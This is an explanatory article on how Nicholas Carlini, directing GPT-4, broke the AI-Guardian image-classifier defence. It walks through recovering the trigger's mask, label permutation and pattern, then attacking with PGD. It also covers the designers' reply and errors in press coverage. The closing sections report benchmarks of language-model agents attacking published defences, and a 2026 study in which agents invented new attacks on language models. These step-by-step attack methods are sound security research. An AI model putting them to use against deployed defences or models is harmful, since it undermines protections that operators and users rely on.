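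This stage uses the weights of f and sends no queries to the service. It also confirms that Neural Cleanse's failure to find the backdoor in the designers' tests was weak evidence of safety, because searching one pair of labels at a time exposes the backdoor quickly.

### Finding the pattern

The attacker now knows which pixels the server overwrites but not what it writes there. Recovering a trigger from a backdoored model is usually difficult, but it is easier here because the service keeps applying the trigger and returning the results.

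Carlini starts with a guess Z′, puts it into the masked pixels of some pictures, runs f on them and reorders the logits with P. He then compares these with the logits that the real service returned for the same pictures, and changes Z′ to reduce the difference:

minimise over Z′ the average of ‖g(x) − P⁻¹(f(M·x + (1−M)·Z′))‖

Here g(x) stands for the logits the service returned. These are fixed numbers, so the attacker only needs gradients through f, which is public. Suppose the service returned a logit of 8.0 for "gun", and the attacker's copy returns 6.5 with a guess of 0.5 for the third pixel. If the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would raise the copy's logit, the attacker increases the guess, and at 1.0 the two sets of logits agree.

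The attacker has to recover the permutation first, because otherwise they would be comparing the logit for one label with the logit for another. Carlini learned this by trying the steps in the wrong order.

Each query returns ten logits, which give the attacker ten equations. A pattern has at most 784 unknown values, and Carlini says recovering it takes 78 examples. Only the masked pixels are unknown, so a small trigger should need far fewer. One of his test triggers covered a 2 × 2 block in each corner, 16 pixels in all, so two examples would give enough equations. This stage adds no queries because he can reuse the pictures he sent to find the mask. In 100 newly trained models, the method recovered every pattern exactly after rounding.

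### The final attack and its results

An attacker who knows M, P and Z knows the whole function g and can compute its gradients. Overwriting some pixels and reordering the labels don't hide those gradients, so PGD works as it would on an undefended network, except that a perturbation can't use the pixels under the trigger.

Knowing the permutation also lets the attacker aim f at the label that the server will translate into the one they want.

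| Stage | Weights of f | Queries to the protected service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Not needed | 785 | Recovered in 100 of 100 models |
| Permutation | Needed | None | Recovered in 100 of 100 models |
| Pattern | Needed | About 78, reused from the first stage | Recovered in 100 of 100 models |
| PGD, own models | Needed | None to compute the perturbation | Over 90% targeted success on each of 100 models, accuracy 0% |
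| PGD, official models | Needed | None to compute the perturbation | 92% targeted success, accuracy 0% |

The last row matters most because it comes from the models that AI-Guardian's designers had released. Carlini used the designers' own ℓ∞ perturbation limit for MNIST, 0.25. The designers acknowledged that the attack fools their defence.

In his introduction, Carlini describes the result differently, as a fall in robustness "from a claimed 98% to just 8%", and the press repeated those figures. He doesn't explain the 8%, and it doesn't appear among his measurements. It is most likely the complement of the 92% targeted success rate, or the share of attempts in which the classifier did not give the attacker's chosen label. If so, the 98% is presumably the complement of a 2% success rate in the original evaluation.

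The classifier's measured accuracy on the altered pictures was zero, though readers of the press reports would naturally take 8% to mean that it still got 8% of them right. If both official figures come from the same attack, the classifier also gave the remaining 8% a wrong label, but not the one the attacker wanted.

### The designers' reply

AI-Guardian's designers said, in comments reported in the press, that the attack needs the confidence vector, which a real service may not return. They also said that some other triggers would resist the method that finds the mask.

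The first point is true of the attack as published. If the service returned only its top label, the all-black picture and most of its 784 variants would get the same label, and the attacker would learn almost nothing. But by Carlini's account, the original threat model let attackers see the logits, and the reply removes that access. Even if AI-Guardian resists attackers who can't see the logits, that doesn't show it resists those who can.

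That other claim is not very promising either. An accuracy of 0% means that every picture tested has an adversarial example within the budget, and the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump can search for such examples using labels alone. They don't need the mask, the pattern or the permutation, because they treat the whole service as one unknown function. Withholding the scores would make an attack need more queries, as it did in the tests on Inception v3, but it wouldn't make the classifier more robust.

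Labels alone could probably reveal the mask as well. The attacker would first find a picture on the boundary between two labels, as HopSkipJump does. There, changing a single pixel may flip the label, unless the trigger covers that pixel. Suppose changing an uncovered pixel flips the label half the time. With 17 such pictures, the chance of missing even one of up to 784 uncovered pixels would be below 1%. At about 800 queries per picture, the search would take roughly 14,000 queries instead of 785. This is only a calculation, and a real attack might need many more queries because pixels near the border of a picture often have little influence.

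In his appendix, Carlini also mentions a "zero-query attack", which he left out of the main paper for clarity because it worked well but not as well as the published one. This attack never queries the service, so it can't depend on the confidence vector.

He gives no success rate for it and doesn't describe how it worked. The transcript of his exchanges with GPT-4 suggests that it was a version of PGD he asked for at about the same point in the work. He wanted it to run on f and add fresh random noise to the two outermost rows of pixels at every step, as in expectation over transformation. A perturbation that works whatever those pixels contain is likely to work too when the server writes its trigger there. If this was the attack, it relied on a guess about where the trigger lay, and a trigger elsewhere in the picture might have defeated it.

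The designers' second point is stronger. The search for the mask works because the trigger completely replaces certain pixels, so changing those pixels in the input has no effect. If the trigger instead blended a faint pattern into the whole picture, or warped the picture slightly as WaNet does, every pixel would still affect the output, and changing one pixel at a time would not reveal a mask.

However, an attacker might still recover a trigger that resists this search. If the server computed 0.9 times the picture plus 0.1 times a pattern, the attacker could fit the blending weights and the pattern together, as Carlini fitted Z. For a 28 × 28 picture, that makes at most 1,568 unknowns, which would take about 157 queries at ten logits each. A warping trigger would be harder to recover because it changes each picture differently and may leave no universal perturbation for the second stage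 to find. An attacker would have to model the warp itself, and it isn't clear how well that would work.

The designers also said that Carlini's method doesn't defeat the trigger in a newer prototype. His results cover only the released models, so they don't show whether the prototype is secure. Nobody else seems to have published an attack on it, which could mean that it is strong or that nobody has tried. The useful test would be an adaptive attack by someone who knows what kind of trigger the prototype uses but not the specific trigger. Repeating the 2023 attack would prove little, since the designers built the prototype with that attack in mind.

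### Where the gun came from

The Register, a British technology news site, used the example of a gun that a classifier mistakes for a banana to explain how AI-Guardian was broken. Techreport, another technology site, described a gun mistaken for an apple. Carlini does not report either example.

The main text of his paper describes experiments on handwritten digits. The appendix reproduces his whole exchange with GPT-4, from the first description of the defence to the final attack, and all the code in it is for MNIST. The paper contains no picture of a gun. The official model he attacked couldn't have mistaken a gun for a banana or an apple, because its ten labels are all digits. The attack produced mistakes like reading a 3 as a 7.

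The gun was therefore most likely a journalist's illustration of an adversarial example, which readers could easily mistake for a result. The fruit differs between the two versions, which supports this reading, since it would normally be the same in two accounts of one experiment.

Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 breaks AI-guardian defense with natural language prompts* (2023), a short summary dated 2 August, also wrongly describes the mask as something AI-Guardian uses "to detect adversarial samples". AI-Guardian isn't designed to detect them.

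The gun is a reasonable illustration, since targeted attacks have made Inception v3 output randomly chosen labels, and its label list includes guns and fruit. None of the three stages depends on what the pictures show, so the method should also work on a photograph classifier with the same kind of trigger.

The attack would take more work on a classifier with 224 × 224 photographs and 1,000 labels. Each photograph has 50,176 positions to test for the mask, so that stage would need 50,177 queries, assuming that the trigger replaces whole pixels and not single colours. At Clarifai's 2018 price, those queries would cost about $114. Finding the permutation would be the larger task, with about a million pairs of labels to try instead of about a hundred. This needs no queries, but each pair takes its own short run of PGD. An attacker who cared only about "banana" could look for the partner of that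 one label, which means trying roughly a thousand pairs, and then fit the pattern using that label's logits.

So it is reasonable to predict that a classifier with AI-Guardian could be made to label a gun "banana", but Carlini didn't test this. He also didn't test the attack on a working security camera, where the attacker wouldn't control the pixel values and might not know the weights. The LabSix picture of rifles, which is unrelated to AI-Guardian, remains the better source for a real picture of guns that a commercial service mislabelled.

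### What GPT-4 did

Carlini knew how he wanted to break AI-Guardian and told GPT-4 what to program. The news reports focused on GPT-4 at least as much as on the defence, and Tech Newsday overstated the model's role when it wrote that Carlini had directed it "to create an attack method".

To find the mask, he told GPT-4 to take an example picture, query the defended model with each pixel set to 0 and then to 1, and treat the pixel as masked if the two outputs differed by less than 0.0001. GPT-4 wrote a working function from these instructions. His instructions for finding the permutation and the pattern were similar, usually a few lines long, and each reply took under a minute.

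The mistakes were also his. After the mask search worked, he asked GPT-4 for improvements that he later called bad ideas. He then tried to recover the pattern before recovering the permutation. His first successful method for the pattern tested all 256 possible values of each masked pixel and needed hundreds of thousands of queries. His final version fits the pattern by gradient descent. GPT-4 wrote code for all of these attempts without suggesting that any of them would fail.

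One of Carlini's main complaints is that GPT-4 never asked for clarification or said that it was confused. The transcript has an example that he doesn't point out. In his request for the mask search, he told GPT-4 to record a 1 where the output stayed the same, although by his own definition those pixels have a mask value of 0. GPT-4 followed the instruction and gave a reason why the value must be 1.

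GPT-4 also repeated its mistakes. Its first version of PGD had the wrong sign, so it moved pictures away from the target label. Carlini corrected this, but when he later asked for a function that would make the model return a given label, GPT-4 again wrote one that pushed the output away from it. Carlini found such errors mostly in the complicated parts of the algorithms and hardly ever in routine code, such as a training loop.

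He says he wrote none of the attack code. This is largely true, but he also says he fixed simple bugs by hand when that was quicker, and the transcript includes several such fixes. GPT-4 also drafted much of the paper from his notes, and he checked and edited the result.

Carlini has "no doubt" that he would have finished sooner by writing the code himself. He also compares GPT-4 with students. When he worked on breaking the full honeypot defence in 2021, he also wrote no experimental code, and advised four undergraduates who were new to adversarial attacks. Unlike the students, GPT-4 didn't have to read about the standard attacks first, and it was always available. But the students learned from being corrected, and people can pick up a new idea from a single paper, whereas GPT-4 did poorly on anything the literature seldom discussed. He notes that breaking AI-Guardian required no new ideas.

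### Whether models can break defences alone

Carlini chose the target, devised the attack and noticed when something had gone wrong. Two years later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models could get without that help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, they gave models the code of published defences for image classifiers and asked them for adversarial examples.

To build this unusually large collection, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with 612,495 research papers from ten years, according to the preprint of the same work. They narrowed these down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had published code, but couldn't get most of that code to run within a few hours. This left 46 papers with 51 working implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be short and easy to read. The collection includes defensive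 distillation, k-Winners-Take-All and the honeypot defence, but not AI-Guardian.

For each defence, the model receives 1,000 pictures and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. It may write and run any code. The attack counts as a success if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered pictures.

| Attacker | Teaching defences broken | Research defences broken |
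|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate because the preprint gives both six and nine as the number of research defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke. The gap between the columns is much larger than this uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the originals. Research code is often badly documented, and the relevant part may be buried in a thousand irrelevant lines.

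The preprint also recorded how far the models got through four tasks, which the agent had to complete in order: run the defence as a function that takes a picture and returns scores, make that function differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. GPT-4o, a successor to the model that Carlini had used, completed the same tasks for 12, 9, 6 and 5.

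So most failures came before the attack itself. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the models could take steps along the gradient but never correctly identified why those steps made no progress. Carlini had supplied this kind of diagnosis himself in 2023.

Old software was another obstacle. None of the models in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. AI-Guardian's official model was also written in TensorFlow. Carlini avoided the problem by having GPT-4 convert the model's weights for use with another library, though he had to correct the converter several times.

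The honeypot defence, the one in the collection most similar to AI-Guardian, also survived. None of the models in the preprint lowered its accuracy at all, although Carlini had broken it himself. The benchmark's copy labelled only 37.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, so it may not be a good reproduction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, from 85.0% to 2.0%.

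The highest possible score is below 100%, though nobody knows by how much, so a score of 37% doesn't mean that a human expert would have broken the other 63%. Some defences in the collection are forms of adversarial training, which does make a classifier more robust. On RobustBench, AutoAttack leaves Madry and colleagues' network with just over half of its ordinary accuracy, so AutoAttack would narrowly fail by this standard. Some of the defences had also been broken in earlier publications that the models may have seen in training, which could have raised the score. Carlini, Rando and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because even giving a model the paper that described the attack didn't significantly improve its results.

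These figures are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The clearest sign of this is *Claudini* (2026), in which researchers gave coding agents a library of existing attacks on language models, their results, and a program that scored new attacks under a fixed computing budget. The agents then proposed, wrote and tested new attack algorithms without human involvement, and the best of these significantly outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The targets were language models, not defended image classifiers, and the agents had a reliable score to improve, which someone studying an unfamiliar defence often lacks. But the agents came up with the improvements themselves, work that Carlini did entirely on his own when he broke AI-Guardian.
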